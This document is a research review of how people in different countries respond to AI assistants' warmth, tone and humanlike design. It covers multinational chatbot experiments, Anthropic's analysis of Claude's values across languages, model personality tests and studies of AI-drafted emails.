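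Results from both datasets also contrast with the taarof study, in which models behaved more appropriately when prompted in Persian. In *Tears or Cheers?*, the model Gemma 3 matched Japanese speakers' answers 44 per cent of the time with English prompts and 30 per cent with Japanese ones. Belay and colleagues found that English prompts naming the country often worked better than prompts in the local language. Writing to an assistant in one's own language therefore doesn't reliably help it identify one's feelings.

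### Ratings of tone itself

*Culturally-Aware Conversations* (Havaldar, Rai and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the question about assistants. It contains 48 short conversations, each with five versions of a reply that give the same message in different styles, ranging for example from proud to humble. In some conversations, one person gives another critical feedback. Raters from eight countries picked the version they found most appropriate. This design can detect when two countries rank the styles in opposite orders, which a single rating of offensiveness cannot.

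Some results matched common expectations, such as Dutch raters favouring directness and Japanese raters favouring politeness. Others depended on the relationship. Indian raters, for instance, expected more expressions of gratitude at work than within the family, so an assistant that used one level of gratitude for all of India would get at least one of those contexts wrong.

But the evidence is thin, because each country had only three raters. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how unstable the results from such a small panel can be. Three people rated emoji that several language models had chosen to go with sentences. Removing any one of the three could change which model came first, and one model ranked anywhere from first to last. Differences in how the raters reacted to particular items made up 22.9 per cent of the variance among the random factors. The simple formula leaves this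 kind of disagreement in the remainder.

Havaldar and colleagues also asked five language models to pick the right version for each country. The models averaged 64 per cent for the United States and 49 per cent for India, which the researchers interpret as a Western advantage. But the researchers counted any answer within a range around the raters' average as correct. In their example, three of the five versions fall within that range, so random guessing would score 60 per cent. More disagreement among a country's three raters would widen the range and make the test easier.

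The conversations are also between people, and raters may want something different from an assistant. Two studies of actual chatbots found differences between countries, although neither isolates tone. In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (2025), Latin American participants tagged a chatbot's messages as "disrespectful" more often than participants from the United States did. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.043), and since people had their own conversations, the two groups may have read different messages. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that people in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil found a chatbot more humanlike than people in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea did (average scores of 3.98 and 3.29). The researchers grouped the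 countries this way after seeing the scores, which tends to exaggerate the gap.

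## Surveys and experiments with chatbots across countries

Research on smiles, e-mails and offensive comments is only indirect evidence about AI assistants. A few research teams have asked people in several countries about AI itself, and fewer have had them talk to the same chatbot. The surveys and experiments don't always agree, partly because people find it hard to predict how they will react to a machine they have not used.

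### What people say they want

For *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people about their ideal AI. Each participant read about one imagined system, such as a home manager, a tutor or a program that monitors endangered species. They rated how important it was for people to control the system and to feel connected to it, then chose one description from each of nine pairs. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 5, and the percentage who chose the more humanlike or independent description in four of the pairs.

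| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| AI has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| AI needs care as well as giving it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| AI keeps a personal connection with people | 21% | 36% | 66% |
| AI behaves differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |

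Ge and colleagues predicted most of this pattern. In their theory, European Americans tend to see people as separate from their surroundings and acting on them, while Chinese people tend to see people as connected to their surroundings and influenced by them. AI is part of those surroundings, so Chinese people should be more comfortable with AI that has some influence of its own. African Americans are familiar with both views, and their answers mostly fell in between.

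The Chinese participants rated connection higher and control lower than the other participants did, so a habit of giving high ratings cannot explain the results. They still rated control well above the midpoint and about as highly as connection, so they seem to want both connection with AI and control over it.

The last row, which is relevant to an assistant's character, shows that nearly nine in ten Chinese participants preferred an AI that changes with the situation. A developer who assumes that everyone wants an assistant to behave the same way at work and at home could be mistaken. But the wording is ambiguous. It could describe an assistant that tactfully adapts its tone, such as by being serious at a funeral, or one that is unreliable.

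The groups also differed in gender and age. The Chinese participants were 70 per cent male and on average almost nine years younger than the European Americans. The cultural differences remained when Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. A bigger problem is that all the participants were imagining a future system, and none of the six scenarios described a general chat assistant.

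Psychologists in Canada asked about conversation in two surveys of 1,659 people in total. In one, students of East Asian and European descent at a Canadian university rated how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger and a chatbot. Both groups preferred the friend, but the gap between friend and chatbot was 1.6 standard deviations for students of East Asian descent and 2.9 for those of European descent. Among the students of East Asian descent, those born in Canada expected to enjoy the chatbot slightly less than those born elsewhere, which is consistent with the difference coming from the surrounding culture.

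The other survey compared adults in China, Japan and the United States. Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than talking to a stranger, while Americans expected the opposite. Japanese participants were also more favourable than Americans to chatbots relative to people. Participants also read about somebody else who had formed a bond in a text conversation. Chinese participants approved about equally whether the other party was a chatbot or a human. Japanese and American participants approved less if it was a chatbot, to a similar degree, so a single "East Asian" average would have hidden the difference between China and Japan.

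The Canadian researchers used imaginary conversations because ChatGPT was not available in China, and because a chatbot that spoke worse Japanese than English could make Japanese people seem less fond of chatbots in general. Researchers who use real chatbots avoid the uncertainty of imagined conversations but have to account for differences in how well the chatbot speaks each language.

People in the same country may also want opposite things. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries who described in their own words how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common value, appearing in 49 per cent of answers, while most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter. Some people asked for humanlike behaviour and others asked for the reverse. Many also distinguished between what an AI should do by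 default and what it should do on request, which a single rating of warmth cannot capture. The respondents were all English-speaking online workers, so they may have had more in common than their 75 countries suggest.

### What users report

Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026), in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, surveyed 4,641 people in seven countries in November 2025 about using chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for emotional support. The share who had done so was 59 per cent in the United Kingdom, 49 in Spain, 31 in the United States, 29 in Italy, 25 in Germany, 21 in the Netherlands and 20 in France.

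The 1,343 users then rated how much they trusted the chatbots, what benefits they saw in them and how much they used or wanted to use them. British users were the most positive on all three, followed by Americans, and the Dutch were the least positive. Spain had the second-highest share of users, but Spanish users' ratings did not differ significantly from those in Germany and France, where use was much rarer.

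Country accounted for only 4 to 6 per cent of the variation in these ratings once the analysis allowed for age, education, social status and other personal traits. Amat-Lefort and colleagues conclude that those traits are the main cause of variation, but this doesn't follow, because much of the remaining variation may come from individual differences that the survey didn't measure. Country's small share is similar to the 2.9 per cent that Davani and colleagues found for ratings of offensive comments.

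The percentages of users are less certain than they look, because they describe members of online survey panels and the national samples differed in age, education and social status. The British figure comes from only 312 people. Respondents answered in six languages and may have understood "emotional support" differently, although native speakers checked the translations.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that British and American users may be more positive because chatbots work better in English. If so, the gap would reflect product quality more than cultural attitudes to chatbots. The survey included no other English-speaking country and no country outside Europe and North America, so it could not separate the two explanations.

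Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents*, compared about a million social media posts from the United States and China, written between 2017 and 2023. Many concerned older voice assistants such as Siri. Tasks such as setting an alarm were the subject of 44 per cent of the American posts and 11 per cent of the Chinese posts. Social conversation, such as joking or flirting with the assistant, was the subject of 4 per cent of the American posts and 17 per cent of the Chinese posts. This fits the greater Chinese interest in connection that Ge and colleagues found.

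The same posts give mixed results on warmth. Liu and colleagues measured how closely people's words for these systems were associated with words for warmth, competence and positive emotion. The Americans described the systems as warmer (0.90 against 0.22), but the Chinese described them with more positive emotion (0.27 against 0.02). The scores also seem to change a lot with the choice of words, which makes them weak evidence of a cultural difference. In the American posts, the systems as a whole were strongly associated with competence (1.23), yet text-based systems (-0.82) and assistants like Siri (-0.68) were associated with incompetence.

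### The same chatbot in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, by Robin Schimmelpfennig and three colleagues at Google Research, reports the largest experiments in which people in many countries talked to the same chatbot. The researchers had 3,500 people chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages. They mainly studied how humanlike the chatbot seemed, which is related to warmth but not the same, since a reader can find a reply both very human and rude.

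The first study ran between August and October 2024, with 200 participants in the United States and 100 in each of nine other countries. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and its instructions prevented it from claiming to be human. After four to five minutes of chatting about everyday matters such as food, they rated the chatbot from 1 ("completely machine-like") to 5 ("completely humanlike").

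About 68 per cent gave it a 4 or a 5. The national averages fell into the higher and lower groups already described, which were a little over half a standard deviation apart.

Japan and South Korea are in the lower group with Germany and the United States, while India and Indonesia are in the higher one with Egypt, Nigeria, Mexico and Brazil, so the division is not between East and West. It also doesn't match the usual distinction between individualist and collectivist countries, which would put Japan and South Korea in the other group. The researchers also tested whether the chatbot seemed more human in countries that are culturally further from the United States. The correlation was 0.52, but with only ten countries, it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.127).

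The four countries with lower ratings are all richer than the six with higher ratings, so something connected with wealth might explain the split. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference between people who had used AI a lot and those who had used it little, which is evidence against greater familiarity with AI as the explanation. People in some countries may also tend to choose high numbers whatever they are rating. Ten averages are too few to decide between these explanations.

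The Japanese result also seems to conflict with the Canadian researchers' survey, in which Japanese participants were more likely than Americans to attribute human qualities to technology. But that survey measured general beliefs about technology, while participants in the ten-country study had just talked to a particular chatbot. Someone who can easily imagine a machine having a mind may still find GPT-4o's writing mechanical, especially if its Japanese is stiff.

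Participants also explained in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not. They most often mentioned how well the conversation flowed (32 per cent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24 per cent) and how fast it replied (23 per cent). Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned warmth, and fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. Yet 75 per cent rated the chatbot as conscious when asked directly. Rating scales can evidently prompt judgements that people would not otherwise make, which is a reason to be careful with questionnaires about an assistant's character.

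The percentages for these explanations are rough, because a language model sorted the answers into categories and even the two people who checked a sample of its work often disagreed with each other. The percentages also cover only what people see as evidence of humanity. Someone who doesn't see warmth that way may still prefer a warm reply.

### Casual design and warmth

In their second study, with 400 people in each of six countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested the effects of making a chatbot more humanlike by varying two things separately.

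The chatbots differed in two ways. The first was "design characteristics". The casual chatbot had a human emoji as its picture and a local first name ("Alex" in English). It used slang and emoji, and its replies varied in speed and length. The plain chatbot had a robot emoji, a neutral style, and quick, regular replies. The second was "conversational sociability", which is close to warmth. The warm chatbot showed empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the other kept to facts and the task.

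Each participant talked to one of four versions. The table shows how much more humanlike people found each one than the plain version, in points on the five-point scale.

| Version | Casual design | Warm conversation | Effect on humanlike rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | No | (baseline) |
| Casual | Yes | No | +0.204 |
| Warm | No | Yes | +0.181 |
| Casual and warm | Yes | Yes | +0.386 |

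The separate effects of casual design and warmth add up to 0.385, almost exactly the effect of using both, so there is no sign that either makes the other more effective. The combined effect is about a third of a standard deviation, smaller than the gap between the two groups of countries in the first study. No version of the chatbot seemed significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

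People also wrote more to the casual and warm version than to the plain one, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.25). The paper's text describes this figure as the number of messages, but a chart labels it as their length, so it is unclear which was measured. This doesn't necessarily mean people enjoyed the conversation more. The warm chatbot asked follow-up questions, which people tend to answer, and it also wrote more itself, which may have encouraged people to do the same.

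The researchers measured trust by what people did in a game with real money. Each participant received 100 points, worth a small bonus, and could send any number of them to the chatbot. The chatbot received triple the points sent and decided how many to return. Someone who sent 60 points would keep 40, and the chatbot would receive 180. If it returned 90, the person would finish with 130, but it could also return nothing.

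People sent almost exactly the same amount to the casual and warm version as to the plain one (d = 0.002). With about 600 people per version, a statistical test ruled out a difference as large as 0.2 standard deviations, which is good evidence that any true difference is small. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly either.

But the game measures whether participants trust the chatbot's generosity enough to send it money, after the researchers told them that it aimed to maximise its own points. An assistant's users more often have to decide whether to believe it. Someone might not trust a chatbot with their money but still believe its answer about a rash, and its tone could affect one decision without affecting the other.

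### Brazil and Japan

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues emphasise that these averages hide differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design made people write more. They also reported more trust in the chatbot, more willingness to use it again and a stronger feeling that it could be a friend. In Japan, people who talked to the casual version reported less trust than those who talked to the plain one, and they were less willing to use it again and less likely to see it as a friend.

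The drop that the researchers report in Japan was for the casual version, which used slang, emoji and irregular timing but remained factual and focused on the task. This version had less warmth than the other two humanlike versions, so the result is evidence against casual design in Japan but doesn't show that Japanese users dislike warm assistants. The paper's discussion makes that conclusion easy to draw, because it describes a general backlash in Japan against humanlike design.

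Even the objection to casual design could have several causes. The casual version combined a name, a picture, slang, emoji, irregular delays and replies of varying length, any of which might have irritated people. Slang is a plausible cause because Japanese verb endings make the level of politeness hard to ignore, and a stranger who skips the polite forms may seem rude. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest instead that Japanese people are used to humanlike machines and quicker to notice when one seems fake. Testing the slang, the delays and the picture separately would help distinguish these explanations.

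The differences between countries may also be smaller than they seem. With about 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only effects of 0.4 standard deviations or more. If a version had a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations in some country, the study would miss it about 70% of the time.

Participants rated the casual and warm version significantly more humanlike than the plain one in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that the effect was reliable in every country. The split does not necessarily reflect a cultural difference, though. If the true effect were the same everywhere, a sample of this size would detect it in any one country only about six times in ten, so three or four significant results out of six would be expected.

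False positives are also a risk. One chart compares three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, which makes 108 comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about five would be significant by chance even if the design had no effect. The three Japanese results are also not independent and are closer to one finding than three, since someone who disliked the chat would probably give low ratings for trust, friendship and future use.

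Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say that the country results are exploratory and do not support definite conclusions about particular countries. They wrote down their plan in advance but never formally registered it because of a problem with the upload. The opposite reactions in Brazil and Japan are a good reason to run a larger experiment in those two countries, but not yet to give them different assistants.

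The pooled results are much stronger. Across the six countries, changing the chatbot's style affected how human it seemed and how much people wrote, but not how much money they entrusted to it. Researchers who measured only one of these outcomes could have concluded that tone matters a good deal or hardly at all, depending on which they chose.

### Watching a chatbot flatter someone else

A newer experiment seems to contradict the finding that warmth makes a chatbot more humanlike. *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write both sides of 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot showed one of 13 "companionship behaviours", such as telling the user that a feeling is normal, claiming to have emotions or calling the user "dear". People then read the conversations and rated the chatbot.

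These behaviours made a sample of 628 Americans like the chatbot less and trust its abilities less. A second study of 3,646 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Nigeria confirmed both results, and participants also saw the chatbot as less human. Women and older people reacted more negatively.

Anthis et al. and Schimmelpfennig et al. may have reached different results because their participants were in different positions. Reassurance can please the person who receives it but embarrass an onlooker. The chatbots' behaviour also differed. Some of the simulated chatbots made more extreme claims, such as having a body or a romantic bond with the user, whereas GPT-4o was not allowed to claim human qualities in the ten-country and six-country studies.

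Developers often ask paid raters to judge conversations they did not take part in. If these raters dislike warmth that users enjoy, their ratings will make an assistant colder than its users want. The size of this error could differ between countries. Researchers could test this by having some people in each country talk to a chatbot and others read the same conversations.

### When the subject is abortion

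For *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans*, Isabel Villanueva and colleagues had 316 people in the United States and 289 in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua talk to versions of Llama, Meta's language model. They discussed contentious subjects such as abortion, the death penalty and genetically modified crops, in English, Spanish or Portuguese. Some versions presented several points of view, while one was designed to keep defending a single opinion.

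Americans were less likely to tag the chatbot as "disrespectful" when it presented several views than when it was stubborn. Latin Americans used the tag more often, and their use of it did not depend on the version. The comments that the researchers quote are about the content of the chatbot's answers, so Latin Americans may not have been objecting to its manners. A Brazilian complained that an answer lacked knowledge and read like a school exam essay, and a Colombian wanted more about farmers' incomes.

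People may therefore experience ignorance of their country as disrespect. If so, making the assistant more polite in Portuguese would not solve the problem, and adding courtesy to a shallow answer might make it worse. But two comments only illustrate this possibility. A better test would compare knowledgeable and ignorant replies written in the same tone.

The experiment also measured whether the conversations increased empathy with people from other cultures. The researchers report an increase for Americans but not for Latin Americans. The effect was indirect. Americans who enjoyed the conversation more, or were more satisfied with the chatbot, showed slightly more empathy. This link does not prove that the chatbot's approach caused the change, because people who are already more empathetic may also enjoy such conversations more.

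### What remains untested

None of the experiments with live chatbots used a current model, which matters most for results that depend on fluency. If conversational flow makes a chatbot seem human, a model that writes better Japanese or Arabic could change how countries compare, even if their norms have not changed. Repeating the ten-country study with a new model would be fairly cheap and would show how quickly such findings go out of date.

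The experiments also used only text. In the posts that Liu and colleagues analysed, Chinese users associated voice assistants with more warmth than text-based ones, while American users associated them with less. Those scores are too unstable to rely on, but they suggest that developers should not assume results for text apply to speech. Listeners may also be better at reading voices from their own country, as the experiments on recognising emotion showed.

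Another gap in the research is how people respond to an assistant's tone when the advice is high-stakes. A casual style that does no harm in a conversation about cooking may be unwelcome from an assistant explaining a biopsy result. People might also trust a warm assistant more when they are frightened, even if they don't trust it more in a game. Amat-Lefort and colleagues found in their survey that many people already bring serious problems to chatbots, but they did not compare ways of responding to those problems.

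For developers who want frank assistants, the most important gap in these studies may be the lack of a comparison of how people in different countries react to harsh feedback. Americans who received blunt corrections in the experiment by Cox and colleagues called the chatbot "rude" and "bossy", and some wanted to rebel against it. Nobody repeated that experiment in Germany or South Korea. The simulated conversations in *CompanionSim* include a chatbot that dismisses what the user says, but the raters judged it without being dismissed themselves.

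Such an experiment would have to give everyone the same criticism in different tones. *Mind the Style* (2026) did this with directions, using a navigation chatbot that revealed a fixed route step by step in either a friendly or a direct style. The friendly version also added a few local tips, which makes the comparison slightly less clean. Researchers could decide in advance which faults in a business plan the chatbot will point out, and vary only how it presents them. They would also need native speakers in each country to confirm that the harsh version is equally harsh in every language.

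Finally, people in these experiments used the chatbot for only four or five minutes, which is enough to react to its tone but not to form a lasting view of its character. With longer use, they might stop noticing an assistant's emoji or start to find them unbearable. A study of character would have to give people in several countries the same assistant for weeks, and ask them at intervals what they think of it and whether they still want to use it.

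## Observations of assistants in real use

In the largest chatbot experiments, people in several countries talked to the same model in their own languages. But a model writes different text in each language. If its Hindi replies are friendlier than its Russian ones, people in India and Russia could rate it differently even if their tastes were identical. Evidence from assistants in use suggests this is a real problem.

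### Claude in 20 languages

The largest study of how an assistant's manner varies by language is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, from July 2026. It examined conversations in which a user asked Claude for something with no single right answer, such as advice on a new job. The sample contained 309,815 of these conversations from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. It included roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) with the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai.

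The analysis took several steps:

1. The researchers started with 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's replies, and merged those with similar meanings into 339.
2. Claude read every conversation and marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in the replies. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed.
3. The researchers controlled statistically for task, topic and user values, so that they were comparing replies to similar requests.
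4. They looked for values that tend to appear together. Replies that Claude labelled "warm" were often also "encouraging" and less often "rigorous", so a single scale from warmth to rigour can summarise many labels.

This produced four scales, which Anthropic calls axes.

| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages that lean each way |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth or rigour | Encouragement, positive framing / accuracy, transparency | Hindi, Arabic / English, Russian |
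| Deference or caution | Accommodation, respect for preferences / harm reduction, responsible guidance | Arabic / English |
| Depth or brevity | Nuance, critical thinking / brevity, compliance | English / Arabic |
| Candour or execution | Honesty, intellectual humility / results, optimisation | Dutch / Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages in warmth and rigour. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed people's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. In Anthropic's example, two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, come away with different impressions of how good it is.

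That difference may go beyond tone. The two replies about the coffee subscription gave nearly the same advice in different words. But challenging an assumption is part of the advice, so a Hindi speaker with the same plan might get a kinder version of the warning about trial customers, or no warning at all. The reply's position on the axis would not show which had happened, because more encouragement and fewer corrections both move a reply towards warmth.

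After the controls, the four axes capture about 15 per cent of the remaining variation in Claude's values between conversations. This figure is not the share of Claude's behaviour that language explains.

For scale, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 standard deviations towards warmth and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.10 towards rigour, a gap of 0.27. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random Sonnet conversation would be warmer than a random Opus one about 58% of the time. If the gap between two languages were twice as large, the figure would be only about 65%. An average difference of this size could affect millions of conversations and still be hard for any one user to notice.

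Controlling for users' values may also make the results understate how much users' experiences differ. If Hindi speakers write more warmly to Claude and it responds in kind, the controls remove some of that extra warmth from the figures, even though Hindi speakers still receive it. The adjusted figures are still the right ones for comparing replies to the same kind of request.

### Who decides that a reply is warm?

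Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels and was also one of the three models studied. If it tends to label Hindi text as warm regardless of its content, the study would find that Claude is warm in Hindi even if it isn't. The Decoder reports that Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested 800 conversations translated into eight languages. If the labels change when only the language does, the labeling is probably biased. Anthropic could not rule out that some bias remains.

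The translation test is sensible, but a translator often has to change the tone, for instance by choosing a level of politeness that the original doesn't specify. If a translated reply gets a different label, the judge may be biased or the translation may really be warmer.

Anthropic did not ask users how the replies came across. Hindi has several words for "you" with different levels of respect, so a Hindi speaker may see only ordinary good manners in a polite form that a model judge would rate as warm. The study therefore shows that Claude's wording differs between languages, at least when another copy of Claude rates it, but not that people in India find Claude warmer than people in Russia do.

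Anthropic argues that the method tracks something real because the results match people's impressions of the models, such as Sonnet 4.6 being warm and Opus 4.7 rigorous. The Decoder points out that this match is not an independent check, since some of those impressions come from Anthropic's own staff and publications. The match is also imperfect. Anthropic calls Opus 4.7 the most rigorous of the three models, but its average is an estimated 0.07 standard deviations towards rigour, slightly less than Opus 4.6's. This estimate assumes that the three models' averages on each axis roughly cancel out, as they should because the sample drew equally on each model.

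The cause of the language differences is also unknown. Anthropic suggests that character training may work better in languages with more data, or that professional writing makes up more of the training text in some languages than in others. Claude may also be following the conversational norms of each language. The company says it doesn't yet know how much of the variation is desirable.

### Different readers or different replies?

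In ordinary use, Hindi speakers see mostly Hindi replies and Russian speakers see mostly Russian ones, so a difference in their ratings could come from the readers, the replies or both. The invented warmth ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 7, show how misleading comparing the two groups' ratings can be.

| Case | Readers | Hindi replies | Russian replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers agree | Hindi speakers | 5.5 | 4.5 |
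| | Russian speakers | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Hindi speakers are stricter | Hindi speakers | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| | Russian speakers | 5.5 | 4.5 |

A researcher who asks each group only about replies in its own language will see just two of the four numbers in each case. When the two groups agree, those numbers are 5.5 and 4.5, so the researcher may report a cultural difference that doesn't exist. When Hindi speakers rate every reply a full point lower, both numbers are 4.5, so the researcher may wrongly report that culture makes no difference.

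To get the missing numbers, researchers would need a balanced design, like the one used to test for an in-group advantage in recognising emotions. They could translate each set of replies and show both sets to both groups, though translation might alter the tone. Or they could ask bilingual people to rate the originals. Bilingual people may have unusual tastes, but their ratings can at least show whether the same person finds the Hindi replies warmer than the Russian ones.

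This problem affects the ten-country experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues. If GPT-4o, like Claude, is warmer in Arabic and Hindi than in English, that may partly explain why it seemed more humanlike in Egypt and India than in the United States. But warmth alone probably cannot explain the gap. The higher and lower groups of countries differed by about 0.69 points, whereas instructions to be warm raised humanlike ratings by only 0.18 points in the follow-up experiment. To explain the whole gap, the difference in warmth between languages would need to have almost four times the effect of those instructions.

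Replies would still vary by country if assistants used English everywhere. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models about 376,000 questions from Reddit forums devoted to seven countries, including India, Turkey and the United States. Fewer than 1,000 of the roughly 1.1 million replies were in a language other than English. Replies written from the position of a cultural insider were more likely to show empathy, but the strength of this link varied by country.

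Model judges applied these labels too, though Pawar and colleagues had two people check samples of 150. They accepted about 95 per cent of the empathy labels, but one accepted all the insider labels and the other only three-quarters. Questions in the Korean forums were most often about food, and those in the American forums about current and historical events, so the researchers compared replies within the most common topics. An international test of tone would still do better to give every country the same questions.

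### Asking a chatbot about its personality

Another way to compare languages is to give chatbots a personality test. A 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science* tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat. According to PCWPlus.hu's *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news article, the researchers used the Big Five Inventory-2, which has 60 questions about traits such as agreeableness and conscientiousness. The chatbots took it in English and Chinese, and Le Chat, made by a French company, also took it in French. The researchers repeated every test 30 times and found that the answers depended on the language.

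The repetitions help to rule out chance, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. But 30 runs of one model are not equivalent to 30 people, and they cannot show whether the difference would remain with a new translation of the questionnaire. If a Chinese question implies a slightly stronger trait than the English one, a chatbot could score lower without treating users any differently.

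Questionnaires can still be informative. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a test framework that researchers led by the University of Cambridge and Google DeepMind developed for 18 models. The researchers used the framework, which the school calls the first scientifically validated one of its kind, to measure and influence the models' "synthetic personality". If scores are consistent and instructions change them in the expected direction, they are more than noise.

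It is less clear how well the scores predict a chatbot's other behaviour. People taking a personality test can remember how they have treated others. A model in a new conversation usually has no record of earlier conversations, and its answer to "I am considerate" comes from its training and the prompt. A developer could train a model to describe itself as considerate without making its feedback any gentler. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) noted that most earlier work on the personality of language models relied on simplified self-reports and did little to check them against behaviour.

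Self-reports may also be flattering. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, from November 2026, reports on a comparison of how seven models and 70 people described themselves. The models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. That may be accurate, since poor sleep cannot make a chatbot irritable. It may also reflect training that rewards pleasant answers, including answers about oneself, and the questionnaire cannot distinguish between these explanations.

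A difference between a chatbot's English and Chinese self-reports is good evidence that language affects its output. It also shows how the chatbot would describe itself if a user asked. But it doesn't show that the chatbot would give kinder feedback on a business plan in one language than in the other, and users judge its character by the replies they get. Researchers could test the link by giving several models the self-report questionnaire and a set of ordinary requests in each language, then asking native speakers to rate the replies. If models that call themselves more agreeable in Chinese also seem more agreeable to Chinese readers, the questionnaire would be a less expensive substitute for those readers' ratings.

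Anthropic's study avoids the problem of self-description because it used replies to real requests. Both this study and the questionnaire study found that language matters, but they can't confirm each other's details. Claude was not among the five chatbots given the questionnaire, and agreeableness on a personality test is not the same as a position between warmth and rigour.

### Answering as a native speaker

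A developer who cannot read Korean might try to find out how an assistant treats Korean users by asking it to answer in English as a native Korean speaker would. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether this shortcut works. They took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an online advice forum and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 12 languages other than English, they compared two kinds of answer:

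- **Native-language answers.** The model received the question in the language and answered in it, and the researchers then had the answer translated into English.
- **Persona answers.** The model received the English question and answered in English as a "native speaker" of the other language.

In one example, a user's boyfriend responds to every complaint with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested telling him, "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack." Its answer in the persona of a Korean speaker suggested telling him that if he made all feedback about his intentions, "we're not solving anything." GPT-4o, as judge, gave the Korean answer 5 out of 5 for attention to the other person's feelings and the persona answer 3.

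The general pattern was similar. Persona answers contained more words about support and belonging and had a more positive tone, but they were less concrete, less attentive to the other person's feelings and less helpful in planning what to do. When the models had to choose between confronting someone, withdrawing and looking for a less confrontational solution, the persona made them more likely to favour confrontation.

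The persona answers would therefore have scored as warmer on a simple count of friendly words, but a judge looking at the whole answer found them less considerate. This is a problem for any automatic measure of warmth, including one used to compare languages.

Translation may explain part of the gap. The researchers translated the native-language answers into English before measuring them, but not the persona answers. If the translator tends to produce formal English, native-language answers will look more formal even if they seem casual to a Korean reader. The researchers also machine-translated the questions into each language. The Spanish questions scored 0.976 on their automatic measure of similarity to the original and the Japanese ones scored 0.876, so some Japanese answers may respond to a slightly different question. Translating ordinary English answers into Korean and back, then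 scoring them, would show how much of the difference translation can create.

The choice of method made less difference to concreteness and attention to feelings in Japanese, Korean and Chinese than in several Romance and Germanic languages. A researcher who used personas could therefore misjudge the differences between languages as well as the average tone.

Won and Hu's experiment shows that the model's English imitation of a Korean speaker is a poor guide to what it writes in Korean. They do not claim that native-language answers are closer to what Koreans would say, and they note that showing this would require a comparison with answers from Korean speakers. Naming a culture may also do little to make a model's values more representative. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) examined how prompt language and explicit cultural framing affect ten models' answers about values, and Won and Hu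 summarise the evidence from value surveys as showing only limited gains in agreement with people.

### Email drafts

An assistant's tone can also spread into messages between people. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, asked 86 Japanese and 89 American employees to write three emails to an imaginary boss in their own language. The emails asked for a favour, disagreed with the boss or refused a task. Everyone wrote one email without AI. For each of the other two, they could generate an AI draft and edit or ignore it. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect and apologetic.

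In the favour scenario, the writer wants leave at short notice for a friend's wedding. The writer says in the direct draft that missing it is "truly not an option for me", while in the indirect one they apologise several times and say "I humbly ask for your permission". The researchers measured style by counting hedges, apologies and other signs of indirectness or of softening an imposition per 100 words.

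Without AI, the Japanese participants' emails were more indirect and apologetic than the Americans'. When given an AI draft, both groups moved towards its style, the Japanese participants most with the direct draft and the Americans most with the indirect one. Sakai and colleagues conclude that drafts that don't fit the user's culture are more disruptive.

A simpler reason for the bigger shifts is that those drafts were further from what people would have written anyway. Suppose that on an invented scale of indirectness, Japanese people write at 7 and Americans at 3, while the direct draft scores 1 and the indirect draft 9. If everyone ends up halfway between their own style and the draft, a Japanese writer moves three points with the direct draft and one with the indirect draft, and an American does the reverse, even though neither resists or favours foreign drafts.

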